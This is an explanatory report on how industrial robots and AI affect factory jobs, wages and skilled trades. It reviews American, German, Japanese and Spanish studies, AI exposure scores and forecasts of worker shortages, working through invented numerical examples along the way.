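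Chinese state media used the term "unmanned factory" loosely in 2015, when they reported that the country's first was a plant in Dongguan where Changying Precision Technology made phone parts. The plant had cut its staff from 650 to 60, and the manager hoped to get down to 20. If the figures are right, robots eliminated about nine jobs in ten, but the company said people still checked the lines and ran the computers.

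Both plants make small, rigid products in very large numbers. The same conditions allowed FANUC to run its Japanese plant unattended. Chinese car plants are highly automated in welding and painting but still employ thousands of people, many in final assembly. No official statistics count unstaffed factories, but China's factories employ more than 100 million people in total, so unstaffed ones are still rare.

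### When the low-cost rival automates too

The hope that robots will offset the wage gap depends on rich countries automating while poorer ones don't. In the earlier example of a company choosing where to produce, each product cost $3.60 more to make in the domestic factory than in the foreign one when both used the same robots.

Automation still helped the domestic factory by narrowing the gap from $26, when both factories worked by hand, to $3.60 per product. A tariff above that amount, or customers who pay extra for fast delivery, could make up the difference. But other costs now matter more, and China has advantages there as well. If Chinese engineers can integrate the same line for $2 per product instead of $3, the gap widens to $4.60. Even if German factories import Chinese robots, they can't easily bring over the local engineers and parts suppliers.

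Robot makers in rich countries are helping to erode any head start that factories in their home countries might have had, because they also sell to China. Foreign brands supplied about 159,000 of the robots installed in China in 2025, 27 percent more than the year before. Factories in the United States, Japan, South Korea and Germany together installed about 130,000 robots of any brand.

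## What robots have done to factory jobs and wages

Economists estimate how robots affect jobs by comparing places, industries or companies that adopted many robots with similar ones that adopted few, because national totals like Germany's can't isolate that effect. Most of these comparisons find that robots raise output. The main studies find that robots led to fewer jobs in the United States, almost no change in total employment in Germany and more jobs in Japan.

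### How robots can destroy or create jobs

Economists usually treat production as a set of tasks, some of which machines can take over. Suppose a pump needs ten hours of labour at $30 an hour and $200 of materials and equipment, a total of $500. Robots then take over two of the ten hours, at a cost of $21 for each hour of human work they replace. The factory now needs 20 percent less labour for each pump, a reduction known as the displacement effect.

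The pump also becomes $18 cheaper to make. If the factory lowers its price, it sells more pumps, and its customers have money left to spend on other things. Both raise demand for labour, which is called the productivity effect. But the factory would have to sell 25 percent more pumps to keep all its workers, and a 3.6 percent price cut is unlikely to raise sales that much.

If the robots cost $3 an hour instead of $21, the pump would be $54 cheaper. The displacement would be the same, but the productivity effect would be three times as large. Robots that are only slightly cheaper than workers are therefore the worst for employment.

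Automation can also create new tasks, such as programming the robots, which may go to the same workers or to different ones.

### Measuring exposure to robots

Statistics on robots cover countries and industries, not towns. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, therefore estimated each area's exposure from the industries it had:

Exposure = sum over all industries of (industry's share of local jobs × increase in robots per 1,000 workers in that industry)

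The table applies the formula to two invented towns, each with a quarter of its workers in factories.

| Industry | Increase in robots per 1,000 workers | Share of jobs in Town A | Share of jobs in Town B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 40 | 15% | 1% |
| Food | 5 | 10% | 14% |
| Clothing | 0 | 0% | 10% |
| Everything else | 0 | 75% | 75% |
| **Exposure** | | **6.5** | **1.1** |

Town A's exposure is 0.15 × 40 + 0.10 × 5 = 6.5 robots per 1,000 workers. If employment then falls more in places like Town A than in places like Town B, and nothing else explains the difference, robots are the likely cause.

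Acemoglu and Restrepo subtracted the robots that an industry would have added just by growing. They also used robot purchases in five European countries to predict American ones, because an American industry might buy robots in response to its own troubles, such as a wage dispute, and those troubles could also cost jobs. Purchases in Denmark or Italy are more likely to reflect improvements in robots.

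### American losses

Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 722 local labour markets between 1990 and 2007, when the United States added about one robot per 1,000 workers. They estimated that an increase of that size lowered the share of an area's people with jobs by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77 percent, relative to an area with no exposure to robots.

Local areas lost about six jobs per robot, including jobs in shops and construction firms whose customers had less to spend. About three-quarters of the additional people without work stopped looking for it.

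A comparison between areas leaves out benefits that all areas share, such as cheaper cars. Acemoglu and Restrepo used their model to add these benefits, which reduced the estimated national loss to 3.3 jobs per robot and the estimated fall in wages to 0.42 percent. The national figures are less reliable than the local ones because they depend on more assumptions, for example that a robot does the work of three people and cuts the cost of its tasks by 30 percent.

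About 120,000 additional robots would then have eliminated roughly 400,000 jobs nationwide. American factories lost 5.8 million jobs between January 2000 and early 2010, so robots can explain only a small part of the decline. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that Chinese imports reduced local employment about two and a half times as much as robots did.

Over a longer period, ending in 2014, the effect on employment was about 40 percent smaller and the effect on wages about 40 percent larger. One possible reason is that lower wages eventually brought back some of the jobs.

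Areas whose industries invested heavily in computers or machinery other than robots generally did no worse than other areas, and sometimes did better. This fits the task model, in which a machine reduces the demand for labour only if it takes over work that people did.

### Why Germany lost factory jobs but not total employment

Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, applied much the same method to 402 German areas from 1994 to 2014. They estimate that each robot eliminated 1.7 factory jobs and added about two jobs elsewhere, mostly in services that companies buy, such as IT, cleaning and security.

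Dauth and colleagues' estimate for total employment is close to zero and fairly precise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a loss of about 0.3 percent to a gain of about 0.4 percent for each additional robot per 1,000 workers. The American loss, about 1 percent, is well outside that range. The separate estimates for factories and services are much less certain, and neither is clearly different from zero under the stricter of the study's two methods.

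Their data also follow individual workers, and show that factory jobs disappeared mostly because factories hired fewer young people, rather than because they dismissed staff. In areas with more robots, existing workers became more likely to stay at the same plant, usually in a different occupation that was better paid and less routine.

This effect was twice as large in areas with strong unions as in areas with weak ones. Factory job losses were about three times as large in the areas with weak unions. The two groups of areas differ in other ways too, and the estimates are imprecise. But the pattern is plausible, because a company that finds it hard to dismiss people has more reason to retrain them.

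### Evidence from 17 countries and from Japan

Graetz and Michaels (2018), in *Robots at work*, compared industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. To isolate the effect of robots, they used differences in how much of each industry's work suited robots. They estimate that robots added 0.36 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker, which adds up to about 5 percent over 14 years. Robots did not significantly reduce total employment, but low-skilled workers' share of it fell.

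Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2024), in *Robots and employment*, used changes in robot prices to study how robots affected employment in Japan from 1978 to 2017. Welding robots became cheaper relative to assembly robots, which helped car makers, who weld a lot, more than electrical machinery makers, who mostly assemble. Industries whose robot prices fell further bought more robots and employed more people. The researchers attribute the new jobs to higher productivity and output. According to ITIF (2021), an earlier version of the study found that a 1 percent increase in robots due to lower prices raised employment by 0.28 percent.

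An advantage of this method is that an industry's own troubles are less likely to affect the price of robots than its decision to buy them. But Japanese car makers were expanding around the world in these decades. If their large orders made welding robots cheaper, growth in the car industry would have caused both the fall in prices and the hiring.

Japan was also unusual in adopting robots very early and making them itself, as Adachi and colleagues point out in a column for the research institute RIETI. Some of what Japanese factories spent on robots therefore paid Japanese workers, while American factories bought many of their robots from abroad.

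### Why companies with robots grow while their rivals shrink

Studies of individual companies give the most favourable results. *Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2020) followed Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. Its 2019 version reports that companies raised output by 20 to 25 percent within four years of adopting robots, while labour's share of their costs fell by 5 to 7 percentage points. Employment at these companies rose by about 10 percent, according to ITIF's *Spanish manufacturing firms increased their overall employment by 10 percent* (2019). But Koch and colleagues also found that companies without robots lost a substantial number of jobs.

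An invented example shows how this can happen. Two companies each sell 10,000 machines a year and employ 1,000 people. One buys robots, needs 25 percent less labour per machine and cuts its price. It gains 5,000 sales, 4,000 of them from its rival.

| | Machines sold, before | Machines sold, after | Workers, before | Workers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company with robots | 10,000 | 15,000 | 1,000 | 1,125 |
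| Rival without robots | 10,000 | 6,000 | 1,000 | 600 |
| Both | 20,000 | 21,000 | 2,000 | 1,725 |

The company with robots has 12.5 percent more workers, but the two companies together have about 14 percent fewer. A study that compared the two companies would show an even larger job gain from robots, because it would treat the rival's losses as what happens to companies that don't automate. A regional study would show a loss of 275 jobs if both companies are in the same region, but a gain of 125 if the rival is elsewhere.

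Regional and industry studies have the opposite weakness. In the VoxEU column *Robots and firms*, Koch's team objects that such studies assume all companies in an industry adopt robots in the same way, which hides workers' moves between companies.

A company may also buy robots because it is already growing. If it wins a large order, it may hire people and install robots in the same year, which can make it look as if the robots created the jobs. This is a serious concern because Koch and colleagues found that companies already doing better were more likely to adopt robots, although they tried to correct for this.

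Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri reduced this problem in *New Evidence on the Effect of Technology on Employment and Skill Demand* by studying a Finnish programme that subsidised new technology. The subsidies led manufacturers to invest sharply more, and these companies then employed more people, with no change in the mix of skills. Hirvonen and colleagues found that the companies mostly used the technology to make new kinds of products rather than to make the same products with fewer people. Robots that let a company make something new may therefore have very different effects from robots that take over a welding line. However, the study also covers technologies other than robots, and its main comparison doesn't show whether the growing companies took customers from others.

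### Objections to the exposure method

The most serious objection to the American results is that they may reflect the troubles of the car industry rather than the effect of robots. The share of people who work in car making explains 67 percent of the differences in exposure to robots between areas. American car makers were losing customers to foreign ones in these years, which would have eliminated jobs in the same towns even without robots.

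Acemoglu and Restrepo replied by separating the robots in car plants from all others. One more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the employment rate by 0.46 percentage points if it was in the car industry and 0.37 points if it was elsewhere. Areas with high exposure to robots had not been doing worse than others between 1970 and 1990. Industries with many robots also increased their output, which would have been unlikely if weak demand had caused the job losses. Controlling for imports from Mexico and exports from Germany, Japan and South Korea made little difference to the results.

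These are good replies, but they can't rule out a shock that began after 1990 and affected car towns in particular. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that their estimates may be sensitive to such shocks.

The same objection applies to Germany, where the extra service jobs appeared around car plants with more robots but not around other factories. German car makers were exporting more, which would have created service jobs nearby even without robots. Dauth and colleagues adjusted for trade with China and Eastern Europe, but not with other markets.

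The robot data are also coarse, dividing the economy into only about 20 industries. About 30 percent of the robots in Acemoglu and Restrepo's data had no industry recorded, and there was no breakdown by industry for the United States before 2004. Acemoglu and Restrepo allocated the unclassified robots in proportion to the classified ones, and confirmed that areas with high exposure had more robot integrators. Random errors in the counts would tend to hide an effect rather than create one.

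Ordinary calculations can also make the results look too certain, because exposure in all 722 American areas depends on robot growth in the same 19 industries. Something unusual in one industry would therefore affect many areas at once. Acemoglu and Restrepo used a method that allows for this and found no systematic difference. In the German study, a similar correction nearly doubled the margin of error for factory jobs.

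### What reviews of many studies find

*Robots vs. Workers* (Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic, 2025) combined 644 estimates of robots' effect on employment from 33 studies and 195 estimates of their effect on wages from 19 studies. On average, both effects were minimal, but there were losses in the United States, in manufacturing and in middle-skilled occupations.

Jurkat, Klump and Schneider (2025), in *Robots and wages*, used a much larger set of 2,468 wage estimates from 55 papers and also found an average effect close to zero. Guarascio and colleagues found that economists are generally more likely to publish results showing that robots lower wages, while Jurkat and colleagues found this bias mainly in studies of the United States. Either way, the true effect on American wages may be smaller than the published studies suggest.

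Robots can have affected jobs and wages in individual countries even where the average effect is near zero, because a loss in the United States and a gain in Japan can cancel out. These reviews also combine studies of companies, which mostly measure growth at the companies that adopt robots, with studies of regions, which include some of the rivals that shrink.

Schneider, who also works for VDMA, the German machinery makers' association, has reviewed the studies on productivity. The results suggest that companies and industries with few robots gain less because adjusting to robots is costly, and that those with many gain less from each additional robot. If so, a small plant's first robots may do little for its productivity, as with the first uses of AI at older American manufacturers.

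### Who gained and who lost

Studies in several countries find that output rose faster than pay in the industries or companies with the most robots. In American industries, one more robot per 1,000 workers was associated with a fall of 0.8 percentage points in labour's share of income between 1992 and 2007. However, an earlier version of Graetz and Michaels's study, described in their *How much do robots affect jobs and productivity?* (World Economic Forum, 2015), found that robots raised wages and had no significant effect on labour's share. In the American areas with more robots, income from wages fell but other income didn't change, so the owners who profited from the robots probably lived elsewhere.

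Education had a less consistent effect. Graetz and Michaels found that low-skilled workers lost the most hours, middle-skilled workers lost fewer, and high-skilled workers lost none. In the United States, workers at every education level below a postgraduate degree lost jobs and pay, and those with a postgraduate degree didn't clearly gain. The wage losses were mostly among the lowest-paid third of workers, but reached much further up the pay scale among people without a college degree. American men lost more jobs than women, mainly in factories, while women's losses were mostly in other industries.

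In Germany, robots' effects were similar for people with and without degrees. They differed more among factory workers who had started out in similar positions. Those who stayed at their plant moved to new tasks and earned more, while those who had to leave lost a lot of income and didn't easily recover it. Despite these gains and losses, average earnings hardly changed.

The effects of robots varied by occupation in both the United States and Germany. American losses were concentrated in routine manual work such as assembly. In Germany, machine operators lost, while managers and technical scientists gained.

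Young Germans accounted for about half of the reduction in factory jobs, because factories hired fewer of them. But areas with more robots had more service jobs for them, and more of them went to university instead of starting an apprenticeship, so they may have ended up better off. *Robots, Occupations, and Worker Age* (Deng, Müller and colleagues, 2023) found that at German plants that adopted robots, employment trends were better for young workers than for older ones. Both findings can be true if plants with robots kept hiring young people while their competitors stopped. In the United States, more people in areas exposed to robots claimed retirement and disability benefits, which suggests that some older workers stopped working permanently.

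### Whether the results apply to learned control

The robot data in the individual studies end in 2018 at the latest, so they describe robots that mostly followed fixed programs. Too few robots with learned control are in use to repeat the studies with them. The closest evidence is a study of earlier industrial AI by McElheran and colleagues. It found that plants cut jobs after adopting AI, although firms with more AI added jobs slightly faster over the following four years.

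The task model offers some guidance on what could change. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's version, the effect on jobs depends on how much robots save on each task they take over:

Saving = 1 − (robot's cost per human-equivalent hour ÷ worker's hourly cost)

They assume a saving of 30 percent for the robots they studied. The simplest version of their model, which leaves out trade between areas, implies that with their other values unchanged, robots raise employment and wages only if the saving is more than about 63 percent. To replace a worker who costs $30 an hour, the robot would have to cost less than about $11 an hour. If it cost between $11 and $30, companies would have a reason to buy it, but robots would eliminate more jobs than they created. UBTech's humanoid is still above this range, at $30 to $50 for the same amount of work, while the forecasts for the 2030s are below it.

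The threshold is so high partly because the supply of integrators' services is limited, as Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate. When more factories want robots, integrators raise their prices and keep part of the saving. If learned control removed this limit, the threshold in the same formula would fall to about 33 percent, or a robot cost of $20 an hour. Easier set-up could therefore make robots better for employment as well as more common.

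However, the formula describes a small increase in robots from almost none, and it assumes that displaced workers can move to tasks that machines can't do. Robots that could do most factory work would leave fewer such tasks. In Germany, many of the new jobs were in services such as IT and cleaning, and AI or robots may take over some of that work too.

Robots spread slowly enough that German factories could adjust by hiring fewer young people. If careers last 40 years, about 2.5 percent of workers retire each year, so a factory that stops hiring can shrink by about 22 percent in ten years without dismissing anyone. If robots took over half its work in that time, the factory would have to dismiss people or greatly increase its sales.

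## Skilled trades: which tasks machines take and whether workers are scarce

In 2025 Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, promised that Americans would work as the mechanics and electricians of automated factories. Many people now advise school leavers to learn these kinds of trades, because AI seems to threaten office work more than manual work and employers complain that they can't find tradespeople. For now, machines do much less of a mechanic's or electrician's job than of an assembler's. There is only weak evidence that factories as a whole are short of workers.

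### Four trades, task by task

| Trade | Machines do this routinely | Companies are piloting this or starting to sell it | People still do nearly all of this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinist | Cutting metal to a program, changing tools, loading identical parts | Software that writes most of the cutting program from a digital drawing | Clamping odd shapes, rescuing a job that goes wrong, making a single spare part |
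| Welder | Car bodies and other repeated seams | Robots that scan a part and plan their own weld | Repairs, and work in cramped spaces or at a height |
| Industrial maintenance technician | Tracking vibration and temperature, lubrication | AI assistants that suggest causes of a fault, walking robots that read gauges | Dismantling, replacing and realigning parts |
| Construction electrician | Very little on site | Robots that drill ceilings or mark out floors | Pulling cable, connecting panels, finding faults in old buildings |

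Machines do best at a fixed station, where fixtures hold every part in the same place. A welder who repairs a cracked bracket on a crane has to climb up to it, grind out the crack and reach around the back. The American company Path Robotics sells robots that scan each part before welding it, so they can cope with parts that differ, but someone still has to bring the part to the robot.

One-off jobs are also hard to automate profitably. If a $100-an-hour engineer needs two hours to set up a robot, the set-up costs $200. A $30-an-hour welder who finishes the weld in 20 minutes costs $10, so the robot pays off only after 20 identical welds, even if it costs nothing to run. If learned control cut the set-up to five minutes, the robot would be cheaper on the first weld.

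Diagnosis is different because much of it involves handling information. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists reading manuals, running diagnostic tests, taking machines apart and replacing broken components among a maintenance technician's usual duties. AI models can already help with the first two. The other two often involve physical work that is awkward for a robot, such as reaching behind a guard to loosen a rusted bolt. AI may therefore take over diagnosis, the part of the job that takes apprentices longest to learn, and leave them the physical work. The trade would then be easier to enter, and experience would probably add less to pay.

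The law protects electricians more than the other three trades. Most American states require a licensed electrician to do or supervise wiring, and an inspector usually checks it. These rules make someone answerable for the work but don't necessarily require that person to do all of it by hand. If one licensed electrician could supervise several robots, the licence would protect that electrician's job but not the rest of the crew's.

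### What happened to machinists

Machinists are a useful precedent because computers took over a central part of their trade. Until the 1950s, they read a drawing and shaped metal by operating the wheels and levers of a lathe or milling machine.

Engineers developed two ways to automate machining. In record-playback control, a machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements on tape, and the machine then repeated them. In numerical control, a programmer calculated the movements from the drawing. EBSCO, a reference publisher, explains that record-playback multiplied the value of a machinist's skill while numerical control reduced the need for it, which may be one reason managers were less satisfied with record-playback. Numerical control became the standard. Training a robot on demonstrations is closer to record-playback, because it starts with a skilled person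 doing the job. But once a company has enough recordings, it can copy what one robot has learned to every robot it owns.

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology built the first numerically controlled machine in the early 1950s with money from the US Air Force, but it was too expensive for most factories. Japanese companies developed cheaper versions in the late 1960s. In the mid-1970s, microprocessors made the machines more flexible, and people began to call the technology computer numerical control (CNC).

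In *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing*, Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2022) estimated how far computer numerical control (CNC) spread in each metalworking industry. They started with the types of machine tool each industry used in 1958, then used exports from Japan, Germany and Italy to estimate how quickly each type switched to CNC. By this measure, CNC tools made up to 40 percent of the value of machine tools in the most exposed industries by 1990, compared with 25 percent in car making.

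An industry with 10 percentage points more CNC had about 9 percent higher output per worker and 11 percent fewer production workers. It employed 14 to 21 percent fewer people with no college education, but 19 percent more college graduates. Total employment was about 6 percent lower, but this estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

Regions that used more CNC lost metalworking jobs but gained a similar number in other industries, mainly other manufacturing and trade. Non-union jobs in the affected industries fell by about 15 percent for each 10-point increase in CNC use, while union jobs showed no clear change. Boustan and colleagues suspect that unions accepted the machines in exchange for job guarantees, as happened at a General Motors plant in New Jersey in 1984. Men in these industries also became more likely to return to college.

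These industry estimates compare only seven groups of metalworking industries, so an event that affected one of them, such as a change in aircraft orders, could distort the results. The regional comparison covers 722 areas and is more convincing. Its results hardly change when the researchers account for imports from China and Mexico.

CNC had little effect on the average skill of the remaining jobs. Keefe (1991), in *Numerically Controlled Machine Tools and Worker Skills*, followed 57 machining jobs and found that 30 years of numerical control had lowered average skill by 1 percent or not at all. Skill may still have risen in some jobs and fallen in others. Boustan and colleagues cite evidence that some shops replaced machinists with less skilled machine tenders, who mostly loaded parts, and that plants with CNC later asked for more skills, such as programming, when they hired operators.

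Cutting Tool Engineering's *Shop floor career evolution*, a trade magazine article, argues that machinists are worth more now because they need computer skills as well as the old knowledge of cutting speeds and measurement. But after inflation, the median machinist earned about the same in 2024 as in 2004. The 2024 median was $56,150 a year, or $27 an hour, according to official statistics reproduced in workxyz's *Machinists*. The 2004 median was a little over $16 an hour, or about $27 in 2024 prices. Over the same 20 years, the number of machinists fell from about 370,000 to 299,000.

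### What exposure scores measure

The belief that the trades are safe from AI is often based on exposure scores, which rate how closely an occupation's tasks match what AI can do. Citing a study by Claude's developer, Anthropic, Fortune (2026) reported that 30 percent of workers, including cooks and mechanics, have no exposure. The article describes their jobs as ones that no language model can replicate.

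Anthropic built its measure from records of what people use Claude for at work, so a mechanic's score of zero means that people hardly ever use Claude for a mechanic's tasks. The score does not cover robots, which language models have begun to control.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* combine five such measures. Three rate what AI could help with, and two draw on records from Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. The Bureau ranks every occupation on each measure, takes the middle rank within each of the two types, and sorts the occupations into four groups from low to very high. The three theoretical measures assume AI is no more capable than it was in mid-2023, and most of the five cover only language. The Bureau warns that a low score doesn't mean an occupation is safe from future technology.

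Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, built a similar score for robots. They drew up a list of 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping and moving over rough ground, from 78 documents. A language model then rated how closely each capability relates to each of 52 human abilities, such as manual dexterity. An occupation's score is a weighted average of these ratings:

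Exposure = sum of (ability's link to robotics × its weight in the job) ÷ sum of the weights

Suppose manual dexterity has a link of 9 and reading a link of 2. A job that is 70 percent dexterity and 30 percent reading scores 6.9 (0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 2), and one that is 5 percent dexterity and 95 percent reading scores 2.35.

Sartor and colleagues found that ranking occupations by exposure to robots gives almost the reverse of ranking them by exposure to language models. Across 22 groups of occupations, the rank correlation is −0.93, where −1 would be an exact reversal. Construction and mining jobs are the most exposed to robots and the least exposed to language models. Factory production and repair jobs are also highly exposed to robots.

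Sartor and colleagues call their score an upper bound because it leaves out what robots can do today, what they cost and whether the law allows them, so it doesn't mean that robots will replace builders first. Sewing machine operators and hand sewers rank second and third of 774 occupations. That looks much too high, as did Frey and Osborne's rating for hand sewers.

One reason is that the score adds up capabilities, while many tasks need all of them at once. Sartor and colleagues found that removing touch from their list changed the ranking less than removing any other capability. Yet a robot that can see a screw, reach it and grip it still fails if it can't feel the thread. A high score is better evidence that a trade consists of physical work than that a machine will soon do it.

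### AI as a tool for tradespeople

Tradespeople already use AI to find faults, program machine tools and look up instructions. There is hardly any independent evidence of how much it helps. Vixxo's *AI in the Field* (2026) advertises a voice assistant that guides technicians through repairs of equipment such as fryers and coolers, and reports that they finish jobs 10 to 15 percent faster.

The figure comes from the seller but is plausible. If a four-hour repair includes one hour of diagnosis, an assistant that halves the diagnosis time saves 30 minutes, or 12.5 percent of the total. Even an assistant that found the fault instantly could save only 25 percent, because the technician would still have to do the repair.

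The best evidence on how AI affects novices and experts comes from an office job. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 14 percent on average. The gain was about a third for novices and close to zero for the most experienced agents. In an article by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Brynjolfsson cautioned that the study doesn't show how AI will change the wider labour market. The findings may apply to the part of a repair that resembles a support call, where the technician describes the symptoms and works through likely causes, but they are a poor guide to the rest of the repair.

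An experiment with a real industrial repair is closer to the skilled trades, though it tested headsets that display instructions, not AI. The headsets improved the quality of repairs immediately, but this benefit shrank as people gained experience. Novices therefore gained most in quality, as the novice support agents did in output. The headsets didn't save time until people had some practice.

Knowing the trade still helps people program robots. Deloitte and The Manufacturing Institute's *Taking charge* (2024) notes that people who operate welding robots often need welding experience themselves. Someone who has never welded may not notice that the robot is moving too fast for the metal to fuse properly. If companies stop hiring beginners because robots do the easy welds, they may later run short of people who can check the robots' work.

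### The 1.9 million unfilled jobs

*Taking charge*, a report by The Manufacturing Institute and the consultancy Deloitte, forecasts that 1.9 million American factory jobs could go unfilled by 2033. This forecast is the most quoted evidence of a shortage. The Manufacturing Institute belongs to the National Association of Manufacturers, a lobby group whose members benefit when governments pay for training.

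They first estimated that factories would need 3.8 million workers between 2024 and 2033: 2.8 million to replace retirees, 760,000 because of industry growth and 230,000 because of the subsidy laws passed under Joe Biden. They then assumed that slightly more than half of these jobs would stay empty.

The result depends on that last assumption, and *Taking charge* gives no calculation for it. The 2018 edition, Deloitte and The Manufacturing Institute's *The jobs are here, but where are the people?*, explains its method more clearly. It took the share, 52.7 percent, from a survey of executives about skilled positions then unfilled, and applied it to every job that would open over the next ten years, skilled or not. A job that is unfilled on the day of a survey may be filled a month later, so this method greatly overstates how many stay unfilled.

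The total need is also less alarming than it sounds. American factories hire roughly 300,000 people in an average month, so 3.8 million is about 13 months of hiring spread over ten years. (The comparison is a little unfair, because many of those hires come from other factories and don't replace anyone who retires.)

Earlier editions have forecast poorly. The 2015 edition forecast 2 million unfilled jobs by 2025, but factories had only a little over 400,000 vacancies that year. The 2018 edition expected 1.96 million additional factory jobs by 2028, but eight years later factory employment is about the same. The 2021 edition forecast 2.1 million unfilled jobs by 2030. AlbanyCEO's *US Manufacturing Skills Gap Could Leave As Many As 2.1 Million Jobs* (2021) reports that manufacturers in that year's survey said finding the right people was 36 percent harder than in 2018, although unemployment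 had nearly doubled the number of available workers. The pandemic may explain some of this mismatch, but it still suggests that managers' impressions are an unreliable measure of how many workers there are.

*Reshoring's Bottleneck*, Tutino's article for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, repeats the 1.9 million figure and treats the recent fall in factory employment as a sign that the country has too few workers. But employment also falls when companies have fewer orders. If workers were scarce, companies should be advertising more jobs, raising pay and lengthening shifts as their workforce shrinks.

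| Measure | What a shortage would cause | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Vacancies | More of them | Fell from nearly a million in 2022 to a little over 400,000 in 2025 |
| Pay | Faster rises than in other jobs | Blue-collar pay rose 7.9% between January 2025 and autumn 2026, or about 4.5% a year, but factory jobs have lost most of their pay advantage since the 1980s |
| Hours | Longer weeks | The average factory week shortened from about 41 hours in 2018 to 40 in 2025, though production workers' total hours rose slightly during 2025 |
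| Training | Many more places | Apprentices in advanced manufacturing nearly tripled in two years, to 59,500 in 2023 |

Only the growth in apprenticeships clearly fits a shortage, and it started from a low level. If an apprenticeship takes four years and everyone finishes, 59,500 apprentices produce about 15,000 qualified workers a year. Official projections put openings for machinists alone at 29,500 a year. The recovery in factory jobs during 2026 may have made workers somewhat harder to find, but in October factories were still using less of their capacity than usual.

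Individual companies can still struggle to hire. In the 2018 survey, 66 percent of executives said that skilled workers left them for better pay elsewhere. Those companies face a shortage, but the workers exist and are employed elsewhere. A plant that can't find a maintenance technician at $25 an hour might find one at $35.

Some shortages are probably real. Tutino reports that about a fifth of American plants ran below capacity in 2024 because they lacked labour or skills. More than a quarter of factory workers could already retire, and experienced toolmakers take years to replace. Naval shipbuilding is the most convincing case. The navy's shipbuilding budget has nearly doubled in 20 years, but the fleet has not grown, mainly because there are too few skilled workers. The industry may need 250,000 more workers over the next decade. A country can be short of shipyard welders even if it has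 plenty of people who could work on an assembly line.

### Electricians and the data centre boom

Construction trades are more likely to be scarce, because demand for them has grown quickly. EIG found that building data centres has also increased work for construction contractors and engineering designers. A data centre needs an unusual amount of electrical work for its size. Skillit, a recruitment company for the building trades, reported in 2025 that workers on data centre projects earned about a quarter to a third more than on other sites. Some of the extra pay is for overtime and living away from home.

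Skilled tradespeople can often work in either construction or manufacturing. Deloitte and The Manufacturing Institute warned in 2024 that subsidised building projects would compete with factories for welders and electricians. The fall in factory construction since then should have freed some electricians for data centres.

The number of electricians in the United States rose from about 577,000 in 2010 to 819,000 in 2024, according to official figures, so the trade has so far more than replaced the people who leave. Contractors often say that about 10,000 electricians retire each year while only 7,000 join, but if that had been true for long, the total would be falling.

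Immigration policy is a more immediate risk to the supply of workers. Construction Coverage's *The Fastest-Growing Jobs in Construction* cites an American Institute of Architects estimate that about one construction worker in eight is undocumented. Few are likely to be licensed electricians, so deportations don't directly create many vacancies in that trade. They could even reduce the work available to electricians, who can't wire a building until the walls are up. Troup Howard, Mengqi Wang and Dayin Zhang found that places with more deportations built fewer homes, and that American-born workers in skilled building jobs lost work as a result.

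The larger danger for electricians is that the data-centre building boom ends. Their work depends on how many data centres are under construction, not how many exist. Suppose a region starts ten data centres a year and each needs 200 electricians for a year, or 2,000 in total. If it starts only five the next year, the work falls to 1,000 electricians, even though the number of data centres still grows. Maintenance replaces few of those jobs, since 50 finished data centres with five electricians each would employ only 250.

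Electrician jobs similarly fell by 17 percent after the housing boom, from about 695,000 in 2008 to 577,000 in 2010, and robots were not the cause. An electrician who can also work in hospitals, factories or power grids is less vulnerable to such a fall than one who has only worked on data centres.

### Official projections

The figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections by occupation for 2024–34. The figure for electricians comes from a summary by ACTE, an association for vocational education.

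| Occupation | Median pay, 2024 | Projected change in jobs, 2024–34 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricians | $62,350 | +9% (77,400 jobs) |
| Industrial machinery mechanics and similar trades | $63,510 | +13% |
| Welders | $51,000 | +2% |
| Machinists | $56,150 | 0% |
| All occupations | $49,500 | +3% |

Lutnick was right about which factory trade is likely to grow. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expected factories to add 41,200 industrial machinery mechanics by 2034, the largest gain of any occupation, because automated machines need maintenance. But that gain equals only 0.3 percent of the current factory workforce, so mechanics' jobs can't replace many assembly jobs.

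The Bureau of Labor Statistics' newest *Employment Projections* (2026) forecasts that employment in production occupations will fall by 0.4 percent from 2025 to 2035 because of automation, while total employment grows by 3.5 percent. It forecasts 25.9 percent more jobs at makers of batteries, cables and similar electrical products.

These projections can't confirm or rule out a shortage, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that nearly everyone who wants a job in 2035 will have one, and therefore that the supply of workers will match demand. It also assumes that technology will improve at its past pace, and acknowledges that if progress is much faster, its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results". Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* says that the Bureau adjusts for AI cautiously, and mostly in computing, media, business and legal work.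 The projected growth for electricians therefore assumes no breakthrough in robotics.

### Is a trade a safe choice for a young person?

People who think the trades are safe from automation for decades argue that no two old buildings have the same wiring, robot hands are still clumsy, and one-off jobs rarely repay the cost of setting up a machine. Employment among machinists gives this view some support. Twenty years after computer-controlled (CNC) machine tools had spread through metalworking, the United States still had hundreds of thousands of machinists.

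The opposing view is that variety only delays automation, by an unknown number of years. If learned control succeeds, the same model could work in many different buildings. The forecasts described earlier for the arrival of capable robots range from a few years to several decades. Someone who starts an apprenticeship in 2027 may work until the 2070s, and hardly anyone can sensibly promise protection from automation for that long.

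Trades could also become less attractive before robots can do the work well, if AI pushes office workers into manual jobs. Sartor and colleagues count 17.4 million Americans in office and administrative support. If 1 percent of them retrained as electricians, the trade would grow by about a fifth, and pay would probably fall. Licences and long apprenticeships would slow this, which helps people who are already qualified.

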